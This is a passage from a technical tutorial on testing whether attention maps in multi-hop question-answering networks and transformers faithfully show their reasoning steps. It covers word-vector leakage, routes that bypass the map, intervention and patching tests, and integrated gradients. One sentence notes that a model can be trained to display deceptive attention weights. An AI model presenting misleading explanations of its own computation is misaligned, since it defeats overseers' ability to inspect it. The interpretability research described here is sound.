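1. Delete one sub-question at a time. "What government position was held by the woman?" should no longer produce "Chief of protocol". Yes/no questions need several variants with different correct answers, because a guess is right about half the time.
2. Ask each sub-question alone, with Shirley Temple's name in the second. The network should answer both correctly, which shows that it can do each lookup.
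3. Add competing documents. One could give an invented government post to Joan Caulfield, who played Corliss Archer on stage, so that the answer depends on "in the film". The network should still answer correctly. For a language model, also replace the real names with invented ones in the question and documents.
4. With the competing documents in place, repeat the deletions from the first test, and also delete the document for each hop in turn. Keep the question only if the network passes every test, and calculate the map's location and order scores on the questions that remain.

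Many questions will fail this check. If 27% of bridge questions need several hops, as in the hand-sorted sample, about 360 of the roughly 1,330 HotpotQA development questions in Break that have a forced order would pass. That is still far more than the four maps Jiang and Bansal published.

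## Finding what the map leaves out

An attention map can be incomplete even for a question that needs every hop, because question attention is rarely the only route from the question's wording to the answer. You can find the other routes by working backwards from the answer through the equations or code and listing each component's inputs. Any input that comes from the question without passing through a control vector is missing from the map. The control vector's contents also need checking, because the vector is usually an average of contextual word vectors.

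### Words inside other words' vectors

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a phrase like "red car". One module should find all the cars and the next should keep the red ones. But if the encoder has mixed "red" into the vector for "car", the first module may learn to find only red cars, even when it attends only to "car".

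For example, suppose the plain embeddings are (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "car", and the contextual vector for "car" is (0.4, 1). A step with all its weight on "car" then has the control vector (0.4, 1). If it scores objects by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, a red car (1, 1) scores 1.4 and a blue car (0, 1) scores 1.0. The red car scores higher even though the map shows no weight on "red". With the plain embedding, both cars would score 1.0.

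The mixing can extend over the whole question. In MAC, one LSTM processes the question forwards and another backwards. Hudson and Manning build the whole-question vector from the forward LSTM's state at the last word and the backward LSTM's state at the first. Each state is also part of the contextual vector for its word, so a row with all its weight on the last word may give the control vector a summary of the entire question.

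Two studies measured this mixing in LSTMs, mostly on tasks that classify whole texts. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) computed the average cosine similarity between each word's vector and the text's mean vector, which would be 1 if all the vectors pointed the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for the LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention, perhaps because its vectors summarised the surrounding text.

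Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, passed each word's vector to the classifier by itself. On a task with two news topics, a single word's vector gave the correct topic an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would mean no information. Even the vectors of neutral words must have carried much information about the topic. An encoder for multi-hop questions may mix its words less, since keeping the sub-questions apart helps the network, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a vector represents only its own word.

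### Direct routes to the modules and the output

In Jiang and Bansal's network, the modules also receive the question's word vectors directly. Find scores every pair of question word j and document word s, using h′ₛ = hₛ ⊙ cₜ, the document word's vector multiplied by the control vector:

Mⱼₛ = w₁ · uⱼ + w₂ · h′ₛ + w₃ · (uⱼ ⊙ h′ₛ)

For each document word, a softmax over j turns these scores into weights on the question's words. These weights are another attention over the question, and they don't appear in the controller's map.

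If cₜ were a vector of ones, h′ₛ would equal hₛ, and Find would match the documents against the whole question, much as the single-hop baseline does. A control vector that hardly varied between questions could have a similar effect, because the trained weights could compensate. The modules could then take most of their information from the full question, whatever the map showed. Compare, however, takes only cₜ from the question, so its row in the map is more complete.

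The whole-question vector has its own route to the output, where it helps decide whether the network should answer with words from a document or with yes or no. The choice between yes and no depends only on the memory.

For the Corliss Archer question, the routes are:

```
Step 1   question words --- row 1 of the map ---> control vector ---> Find
         question words --------------- not in the map -------------> Find

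|
Step 2   question words --- row 2 of the map ---> control vector ---> Relocate
         question words --------------- not in the map -------------> Relocate

|
Output   whole-question vector -------- not in the map -------------> Answer
```

The "question words" here are contextual vectors, so even the routes through the map can carry words that have no weight.

MAC has no direct route into its steps, but its final classifier receives both the whole-question vector and the final memory. Suppose a question asks for the size of a cylinder. The memory could hold a general description of the cylinder, and the classifier could pick out the size because it gets "what size" directly from the question vector. No row of the map would need to attend to "size". MAC may therefore still compute a sub-question that doesn't appear in its map.

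Hudson and Manning included this route because some parts of a question have no counterpart in the image. Removing the route lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.8% with the full training set, and from 84.5% to 64.7% with a tenth of the data. The route isn't enough by itself, since a network that received only the question scored 46.8% on CLEVR.

A reader with the code can test for direct routes by saving the control vectors and module weights from the Corliss Archer question, then rerunning the model with these saved values after changing "government position" to "nationality" in the question. If the answer changes to "American", the new word must have affected the answer by a route outside the map.

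### Correct maps beside incorrect steps

Subramanian and colleagues tested a module network whose map was correct by construction. They used NLVR2, a dataset in which each example has two photographs and a sentence that is true or false of them. For each sentence, they gave the network a correct program and correct attention over the words, both derived from the decompositions in Break. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs and counts them, keeps only the black ones and counts those, then compares the two numbers.

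At each step, a module gives every candidate box in the image a probability of belonging to its result. Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples, and Subramanian and colleagues used F1 to score the modules against those boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system that proposed the candidate boxes sometimes missed an object.

The most accurate version of the module network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% of LXMERT, the image-and-text transformer it was built on. But its modules scored only 0.11. In the example about dogs, the network correctly answered "false", although the module for finding dogs was also doing part of the filtering and had missed one of them.

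One cause was the counting module. It received the visual features of the boxes, so it could learn to recognise objects as well as count them. Training then put little pressure on the earlier modules to perform their own functions. In one example, the counting module correctly counted three objects even though the find module's probabilities were meaningless. Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler counters that received no visual features. One added the probabilities, so twenty boxes at 5% each counted as one object. The other used fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

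Another cause was leakage between words. In one example, the find module attended only to "llamas" but selected none of the llamas in the picture. The sentence also contained "eating", so the module was presumably searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none. To prevent this, the researchers masked the words that received no attention and computed the module's input from the rest, after which the module found the llamas.

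They also pre-trained the find and filter modules on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another dataset about pictures, where the correct boxes were known.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter with visual features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counter that discounts overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, with masking | 67.3 | 0.33 |
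| Same, with pre-training | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, with masking and pre-training | 68.7 | 0.47 |

Masking and pre-training together added 0.19, more than the 0.05 and 0.08 they added separately. The final version lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and its modules were still far from the upper bound.

The scores depend on the averaging method. Pooling all the boxes gives 0.11 for the first version and 0.38 for the last, while averaging over each use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55. The last version scores higher either way, but the gap is much smaller with the second method.

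The scores also don't distinguish a module that does the wrong job from one that does the right job badly. Finding dogs averaged 0.71 but finding safety pins only 0.05, probably because safety pins are rare in the data. The llama example is better evidence of a module doing the wrong job, because masking the other words fixed the error.

Even with these qualifications, the result is a serious problem for reading a map as an account of the steps, because the steps were often wrong even though the words and operations were correct in every example.

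Training on answers doesn't necessarily correct such errors. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't correct the mistake. This matters if the rules change, for example to let the car pass a red light in an emergency but still require it to stop for pedestrians. A few labels for the intermediate concepts can help. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves this kind of ambiguity in digit recognition with one labelled image per digit.

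Module networks do not always fail this way. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a network that outlines objects in images, and its modules mostly did their intended jobs. All the modules produced outputs of the same size, so researchers could attach the last module to any earlier one and see which part of the image the earlier one had found. One module, however, turned out to be only a preprocessing step.

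### Text and generalisation

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the study on DROP, a dataset of questions that require operations such as counting and sorting facts from a passage. They marked the correct spans of text for each module on 215 questions. A module's score was

−Σᵢ log(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the total probability that the module puts on the words of correct span i. Lower is better. With programs for some of the training questions, the network had an answer F1 of 65.3 and a module score of 11.2. Adding automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates improved the module score to 6.5 and raised the answer F1 slightly, to 65.7. So better steps don't always cost accuracy.

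The choice of modules mattered too. To find the longest touchdown, one module should find all the touchdowns and another should pick the longest. When there are no modules for sorting and comparing, the find module has to do both jobs, and the module score was 8.4 (lower is better). A network trained without programs also had a module that could bypass the others and answer directly from the passage. Removing that module improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

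The evidence is mixed on whether networks with correct steps cope better with new combinations of them. On NLVR2, the researchers tested programs that were longer than those in training, had more filters, or combined operations that had not appeared together. The networks with better modules did no better, and the one with the worst modules tended to generalise best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Adding labels for the module outputs raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Good performance on new questions is therefore not a reliable sign that the steps are correct.

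### Modules on top of BERT

If the encoder processes the question and documents together, the answer may already be in its vectors before the first reasoning step. Ivison found signs of this when he put MAC cells on top of BERT. A separate model chose two documents, and BERT processed them together with the question. Answer F1 was 74.66 with two MAC cells, 74.64 with eight, and 74.26 with none.

In the documents, the cells attended only to the answer the network then predicted. Ivison concluded that they were probably just "passing on" BERT's prediction. When he trained the first cell to locate the bridge entity, its attention moved there, but F1 rose only to 75.01. For the Corliss Archer question, such a network could attend to Shirley Temple and then to "chief of protocol", as a reader would hope, even if BERT had already found the answer.

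Jiang and Bansal's BERT version raises the same doubt. Its F1 was 71.26, compared with 70.66 for BERT alone, and its exact match was slightly lower, at 56.63 against 56.71. Jiang and Bansal present this as a gain in interpretability without a loss of accuracy, but we would also expect equal accuracy if the modules only passed on BERT's answer. This version matched the expert layouts more often than the one without BERT, even though its modules may have contributed less to the answer.

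To make the model rely more on the MAC cells, Ivison had BERT process each document separately with the question, so that BERT could not combine information from the two. F1 fell to 73.56 with the cells and 73.90 without them, so the cells gave no advantage even then. Most of these questions evidently did not require combining documents once the right two had been chosen, which fits the evidence of shortcuts in HotpotQA.

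### Closing the routes

Each design change below closes or narrows one route. The costs come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

| Route | Change | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other words in a word's vector | Attend to plain embeddings in MAC | Accuracy 98.9% to 98.3%, or 84.5% to 61.4% with a tenth of the data |
| Other words in a word's vector | Mask unattended words on NLVR2 | Accuracy 69.6% to 68.7% with pre-training, or to 67.3% without |
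| Whole question in the final classifier | Give MAC's classifier only the memory | Accuracy 98.9% to 97.8%, or 84.5% to 64.7% with a tenth of the data |
| Later module doing earlier modules' work | Use a counter without visual features | Accuracy 71.2% to 69.6% |
| Documents combined inside BERT | Encode each document separately | F1 74.66 to 73.56 with MAC cells |

Masking is harder to apply to a learned map than to Subramanian and colleagues' correct map. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so masking requires a threshold below which a word counts as unattended. The 2017 end-to-end module networks avoid this problem because their modules already take plain embeddings as text input.

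Another option is to keep the contextual vectors but limit how much they mix. Tutek and Šnajder penalised the squared distance between each word's contextual vector and its plain embedding. On the news task, this lowered the average word's probability for the correct topic from 0.887 to 0.615, while F1 fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. Mohankumar and colleagues instead trained the vectors to point in different directions. On Yelp reviews, the attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% and accuracy fell from 95.60% to 95.40%. On questions about CNN news articles, however, accuracy fell from 63.07% to 58.19%. Their method also gives a weaker guarantee, because two vectors can differ from each other without each representing its own word.

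It is unclear how much performance Jiang and Bansal's network would lose if its modules couldn't compare the documents with all the question's words. They also tested the original Stack-NMN modules, which use the control vector but don't make this comparison. Exact match was 30.87, against 49.58 for their own network. But the two sets of modules differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to this comparison alone.

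*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) replaces the stepwise map with a tree, which the network learns from answers alone. The network computes a vector for every span of the question using only the words in that span, then combines short spans into longer ones. It also estimates which objects in the image each span refers to, so a reader can check whether it matched "red car" to the right objects.

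Bogin and colleagues' model scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE, which combines CLEVR's words and phrases in new ways. MAC scored 72.4% on CLOSURE. When the researchers let every word's vector include context from the whole question, their model's accuracy barely changed on CLEVR but fell to 87.5% on CLOSURE. That CLOSURE result had a standard deviation of 12.1 points across training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

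This design has its own drawbacks. Computing time grows with the cube of the question's length, and the researchers deleted function words to shorten the longest questions from 43 tokens to 25. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, the network scored 76.2%, compared with 81.5% for MAC. Some questions don't divide into suitable spans. For example, "most common shape" requires grouping the shapes, counting each group and choosing the largest, but no separate words describe those steps. The final layer still receives a vector for the whole question, so the network can answer such questions correctly without showing how.

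## Changing the attention to see whether the answer changes

A network's equations show which routes lead from the question to the answer, but not how much the trained network uses each one. To test whether the answer depends on the attention map, a researcher has to change the attention weights, keep everything else fixed, and run the network again. Most methods for doing this come from a 2019 debate about whether attention explains a network's predictions.

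### The 2019 experiments

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks with a single attention layer. Most of the tasks involved sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The others involved answering questions about news articles or bAbI stories and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the main experiments, a bidirectional LSTM mixed context into the word vectors.

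They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the change in output after removing the word, and the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. Kendall's τ compares two rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, depending on the dataset and class, and 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and word removal. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when the encoder did not combine information across words, so much of the disagreement seems to come from that mixing.

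Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. In many cases the output hardly changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as a network that detected diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. Changing its attention weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

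Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. Their networks sorted documents into five or ten classes, and the main ones ended with attention over sentences. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. In 84.2% to 89.6% of cases across four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. In 7.6% to 12.2%, removing the highest weight changed it but removing the random one did not, and the reverse was rare. The highest weight usually mattered more than a random one, but often neither mattered much. They suggest this is partly because documents repeat their evidence. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

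They also removed weights one at a time until the decision changed. In networks with an encoder, removing weights in order of their gradients usually changed the decision with fewer removals than starting with the highest weights. In networks without an encoder, starting with the highest weights worked about as well as using gradients, or better.

### What an alternative map refutes

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 weights separately for each review to reproduce a single number. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained network would produce them.

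They therefore trained whole networks to match the original network's predictions while attending differently. They also trained networks with uniform attention, to check whether the task needed attention at all. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Anemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
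| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |

On two further tasks, sorting news texts by topic, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By that standard, ordinary HotpotQA is a doubtful test of question attention, since Ivison's network scored slightly higher without its control unit.

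The last column of the table supports Jain and Wallace, because networks with quite different maps predicted equally well. But the alternative maps were less extreme than those from the separate searches, and less informative about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processed each word without context and combined the words using weights from a map. On the long film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights.

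Their central argument is that attention may be one explanation without being the only one. For example, suppose three words have the one-number vectors 2, 0 and 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. A network that uses only the average will give the same answer for both maps, even though they have no highlighted word in common. But putting all the weight on the first word gives an average of 2, which may change the answer. The alternative map therefore shows that more than one map fits the answer, but not that the answer is independent of the attention.

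Shuffling the attention weights gives more direct evidence of whether the network uses them. If most shuffles don't change the output, the exact placement of the weights matters little for that input. An alternative attention map obtained by training is weaker evidence, because it comes from a second network with its own parameters. It shows that the task allows several maps, but the first network may still depend on the map it learned. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes in its summary of the debate that researchers can even train a model to display deceptive attention weights.

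### Findings from 2026

The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still concludes that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention. Another review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), argues that looking at attention without intervening cannot establish causes. New experiments suggest that the answer varies with the model and the task.

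In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models on four text-classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate, the share of random sets that the attention-based set beat, ranged from 44.0% to 94.9% and was below 50% in four of the 28 combinations of model and task. On one task, they also measured how well the selected words agreed with those that people had marked as important, and found no detectable correlation between this agreement and the win rate. A good match with a human decomposition may therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness.

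The same attention mechanism can also match the effects of intervention in one setting but not in another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tests a system for detecting fake speech and reports a correlation between attention and intervention effects of 0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in the other. The negative correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

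Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on function words and punctuation in four small language models. The change had no significant benefit in two models, mixed effects in the third and possibly harmful effects in the fourth. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". But the intervention was weak. Attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014, and they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens.

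Some of the mismatch may arise because a token's contribution depends on its vector as well as its attention weight. A large weight on a short vector adds little to the average. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that, for every model and dataset tested, a measure combining the weights with the size and direction of the vectors predicted the effect of removing tokens better than raw attention did.

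### From one attention layer to several steps

Question attention uses the same kind of average, so several attention maps could produce the same control vector. The encoder also mixes information across words, which is as much of a problem here as in the 2019 networks. But three differences affect how to run the tests and what results to expect.

The 2019 networks attended to the text that contained the evidence, even in the question-answering tasks, and passed the attention-weighted average directly to the output layer. In a controller, the network uses the average of the question words to decide what to search for. Changing this average should therefore change the document attention at that step, and a researcher can check whether it does before looking at the answer.

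A multi-hop question also usually states each condition once, and its answer may be any phrase in the documents. With less repetition and so many possible answers, fewer alternative attention maps should leave the answer unchanged. In line with this, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method did not produce different maps for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is weak evidence, since another method might have found some.

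In Jiang and Bansal's network, the control vector from step 1 helps determine the attention and the module weights at step 2. If a researcher changes the attention at step 1 and lets the network recompute the rest, a different answer could come from either step. Holding the attention at step 2 and all the module weights at their original values isolates the effect of the change in step 1. Running the test both ways shows how much of the effect comes through the recomputed attention and module weights.

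### Tests for a two-step map

These tests use the invented attention map for the Corliss Archer question, in which Find attends mainly to "who portrayed Corliss Archer" and Relocate mainly to "government position". To block the shortcut, the documents should include the competing one about Joan Caulfield, the stage actress given an invented government post.

| Change | If the reading is right | If it is wrong | Control |
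|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two rows | Step 1 loses Shirley Temple, and the answer usually changes | The answer and its probability barely change | Swap the two lookups in a comparison question |
| Make one row uniform | That step's document attention spreads out, and the answer becomes less probable | The effect is no larger than that of a random change | Move the same amount of weight at random |
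| Move row 1 to the outer span | Step 1 attends to government posts instead of Temple | Step 1 still finds Temple | Shuffle the weights within each span |
| Move row 2 to the inner span | Step 1 still finds Temple, but step 2 misses her position | Step 2 still finds her position | Shuffle the weights within each span |
| Change "film" to "play" | Step 1 moves to Caulfield, and the answer becomes her post | The answer stays the same, or changes without step 1 moving | Change "film" to "movie" |
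| Change "government position" to "nationality" | Step 1 still finds Temple, and the answer becomes "American" | Step 1 changes too, or the answer stays the same | Change it to "government post" |

Of these tests, only the swap targets order directly. Its control uses questions with independent lookups, where swapping the two rows should not change the answer. On the Derrickson and Wood question, for example, exchanging the rows for the two men should leave the answer at "yes". If the swap harms answers to such questions as much as answers to bridge questions, the network is probably reacting to the unusual arrangement rather than to the loss of a necessary order.

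Swapping the two spans' total weights moves row 1 to the wrong span. The inner span's total falls from 0.85 to 0.15, and the outer span's rises from 0.15 to 0.85. Multiplying all the weights in a span by the same factor preserves the words' relative weights within it, so "government position" rises from 0.07 to 0.40.

The changes differ in size. A convenient measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights, which gives the share of the weight that moves. If each phrase divides its weight evenly among its words, the results are:

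| Change | Weight moved in row 1 | Weight moved in row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the rows | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Make the row uniform | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Move the row to the wrong span | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The uniform test is the mildest, particularly for row 1, because uniform attention still puts 0.67 of the weight on the inner span. If the answer stays the same when row 1 is uniform but changes when row 1's weight moves to the wrong span, the network's first step probably depends on the inner sub-question but not on the exact weights on its words.

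Editing a word changes the input to every part of the network, including the paths that bypass the attention map. The edits therefore test whether the network uses the words at the expected step, but not whether the words reach that step through attention.

Reversing the earlier test for direct routes isolates the map's route. The experimenter saves the control vector for step 2 from the version with "nationality" and inserts it into a run of the original question. If the control vector directs the second lookup, the answer should change to "American" even though every other component still receives "government position". If the answer stays the same, something other than the control vector may be directing step 2. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, calls such a replacement patching. Setting a value to zero or to an average is ablation.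 The uniform test is close to ablation because it replaces the control vector with the plain average of the question's word vectors.

### Scoring the tests

Before any other test, the researcher should put the original attention weights back in by hand and confirm that the output is identical. If it differs, something besides the attention is changing.

It also helps to record the probability of the original answer as well as whether the answer changed, because that probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the top answer. The document attention at each step is also worth recording because it shows whether the first or the second lookup failed.

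Basu and Chakraborty's random baseline adapts easily to these tests. For each question, an experimenter can make 50 random changes that each move as much weight as the targeted one, and count how many lower the answer's probability by less than the targeted change does. If the choice of words doesn't matter, the targeted change should lower the probability more than a random one about half the time. Some random changes will also move weight between the spans, so a rate only modestly above half could still reflect a real effect.

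Claims about a network design also need several training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention maps were similar on short film reviews but varied considerably on records of patients without diabetes, even though no one had tried to alter them. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on some datasets. A swap that changes one trained network's answers supports the reading of that network's map, but another run of the same design might have learned to rely on a different route.

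### Control vectors the network never met in training

A changed answer is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. During training, Relocate may have received only control vectors that resemble outer sub-questions. After a swap, it receives one about who portrayed whom, and it may fail because it wasn't trained on such vectors. The answer would then change whether or not the original map described the computation well.

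*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of a set of interventions within some tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the states those interventions create. With a swap on an ordinary network, an explanation could meet the first condition but not the second.

The result can reverse depending on how the words are changed. In addition to deleting words, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with words from other examples, which kept the text at its original length. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, so the evidence from Qwen is much stronger.

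Several precautions reduce the problem for question attention:

- Keep each row's sum at one. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason, since otherwise the average would shrink towards zero in a way the network never met in training.
- Prefer patching where possible. A control vector from another real question, taken from the same step, is more likely to be familiar than one from an artificial row.
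- Measure how far each altered control vector lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and see whether the effect persists among the closest ones.
- Give more credit to specific predictions. Damage alone could make the network answer wrongly, but it is unlikely to produce "American" or Caulfield's post time after time.

Another solution is to train the network on altered attention weights until they are familiar. But this changes the network, which may learn to ignore the attention because the weights are unreliable. The test would then describe the retrained network rather than the one that produced the map.

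### Retraining without the attention

Designers usually assess attention by removing it and retraining the model from scratch. Hudson and Manning replaced MAC's attended control vector with the vector for the whole question at every step, and reported that accuracy on CLEVR fell from 98.9% to 80.7%. They take this as evidence that dividing the question into simple operations helps.

In another variant, the control vector could still change from step to step, but the network did not have to build it from the question's words. Accuracy was 95.3%, although training took about six times as long to converge. Removing the weights over words therefore did not cause most of the loss in accuracy. The network mainly needed a different instruction at each step, and attention over the words was one way to produce it. The word attention mattered more with a tenth of the training data, where removing it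 lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 63.2%.

These results show that question attention helps MAC learn, but not that any particular attention map is faithful, because they compare networks with different parameters. A network trained without attention could learn another method, so equal accuracy would not prove that the original network ignored its map. A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the map is faithful either. The attended vectors could make training easier while the trained network relies on information that the encoder has spread across the words, and then the highlighted words would still be misleading.

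Intervention avoids this difficulty by keeping the trained parameters. It tests how this network uses its attention on this question, while retraining measures how well a network could learn without that attention. A study that reports both can show separately whether the attention design is useful and whether the attention weights reliably indicate the sub-questions and their order.

### Measuring the influence of each question word

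Researchers can also measure a word's influence on the answer without using attention weights at all. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, did this with integrated gradients. The method starts from an empty question and blends gradually towards the real one, adding up how strongly the answer's probability responds to each input along the way. For input number i, the influence is

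(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x holds the numbers that represent the question, x′ those for the empty question, and F is the probability of the answer. A word's influence is the total for its numbers. The influences of all the words add up to the difference between the answer's probability with the real question and with the empty one. They cover every route through the network, including those that an attention map omits. The half-blended questions are themselves unfamiliar inputs, though, so the researchers checked the results by editing real questions.

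One network answered questions about photographs with 61.1% accuracy. It correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", but it gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". When the researchers replaced a question's subject with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", the network kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. They chose nouns that consistently had little influence, so other nouns might have changed more answers.

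Deleting every word except "color" from all the questions left the network with more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% even with empty questions, because it was getting many of its answers from the picture and from what kind of answer was common.

The same study also examined Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. Mudrakarta and colleagues measured each word's influence on each choice, which comes closer to a stepwise map. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one operation was "first", which picks the top row. Information about which column names matched the question had an influence of 1.96 on that choice, and "gold" had an influence of 0.98. "Most", the word a reader would expect to be responsible, had an influence of −0.62. The answer was correct only because the table was already sorted by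 gold medals. On tables with rearranged rows, the network's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

For a multi-hop network, the same calculation could use the document attention on Shirley Temple at step 1 instead of the answer's probability. The words of the inner sub-question should then have most of the influence. If "government" has a large influence on that step but almost no weight in row 1, it probably affects the first lookup through another word's vector or by a route outside the map.

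## Reading attention heads in transformer language models

Current language models are transformers, and they have no controller that computes one set of weights over the question at each step. Their closest equivalent is the attention head. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes separate weights for every token whose vector it updates. If that token, the reading position, is number i, its weight on token j is

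aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where the query q and the key k are learned transformations of a token's vector, each with d entries. The head's output is again a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The value vector f(xⱼ) is another learned transformation of token j's vector. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the reading position's existing vector, applies a small feed-forward network, and passes the result to the next layer.

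For the 18-word Corliss Archer question, a two-step controller produces 36 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 1,024 heads, produces about 175,000, even if every word is a single token and the prompt contains nothing else. To get a map with one row per step, a researcher has to choose which heads, layers and reading positions to use.

### Three stand-ins for a reasoning step

| Stand-in | One row of the map | Main difficulty |
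|---|---|---|
| Depth | One layer, at a fixed reading position | Layers may handle the hops together or in reverse |
| Position in the question | One question token, in chosen layers | No token can draw on later words |
| Written reasoning | One sentence that the model writes | The attention may only serve to copy words |

Layer depth seems a natural way to order the sub-questions because the layers always run in the same sequence. In some small models, depth does track the reasoning steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a model trained on a symbolic task that moves up a tree one level per layer.

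A model can also work through a chain backwards. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer to follow chains of jumps through a sequence. Each number in the chain gives the distance to jump back, and the chain ends at a letter. In one example, the last jump goes from a 6 to the letter n. The first layer makes this jump by copying n to the position of the 6. The second layer copies n to the number that points to the 6, and the fourth copies it to the end of the sequence, where the model answers. Reading the layers from first to last would therefore give the hops in reverse order.

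In the same example, the head at the last token already puts most of its attention weight on the right position in the second and third layers. This has no useful effect because n hasn't reached that position yet, so the head can't copy it.

A language model could likewise attach "chief of protocol" to Shirley Temple's name before working out that the Corliss Archer question is about her. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in larger models, the answer to the final hop often becomes readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the bridge entities do. This happens more often as the number of hops grows, so layer depth is a poor guide to the order of sub-questions in questions with many hops, which would be the best test of order.

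### The causal mask and the Corliss Archer question

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the Corliss Archer question, the outer sub-question comes first, so no head can use the inner sub-question when computing the vectors for "government position". The model can identify Shirley Temple only at the later words, and it can look up her position only there or further on, for example at the question mark or the first word of the answer.

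A map with one row per question word, read from left to right, starts with "government position" whatever the model does, because the rows follow the question's word order. A word also can't attend to later words, so "portrayed" can put weight on "government" but not the reverse. In the reworded question, which begins with "The woman who portrayed", the order is reversed, so "government position" can draw on the whole inner sub-question.

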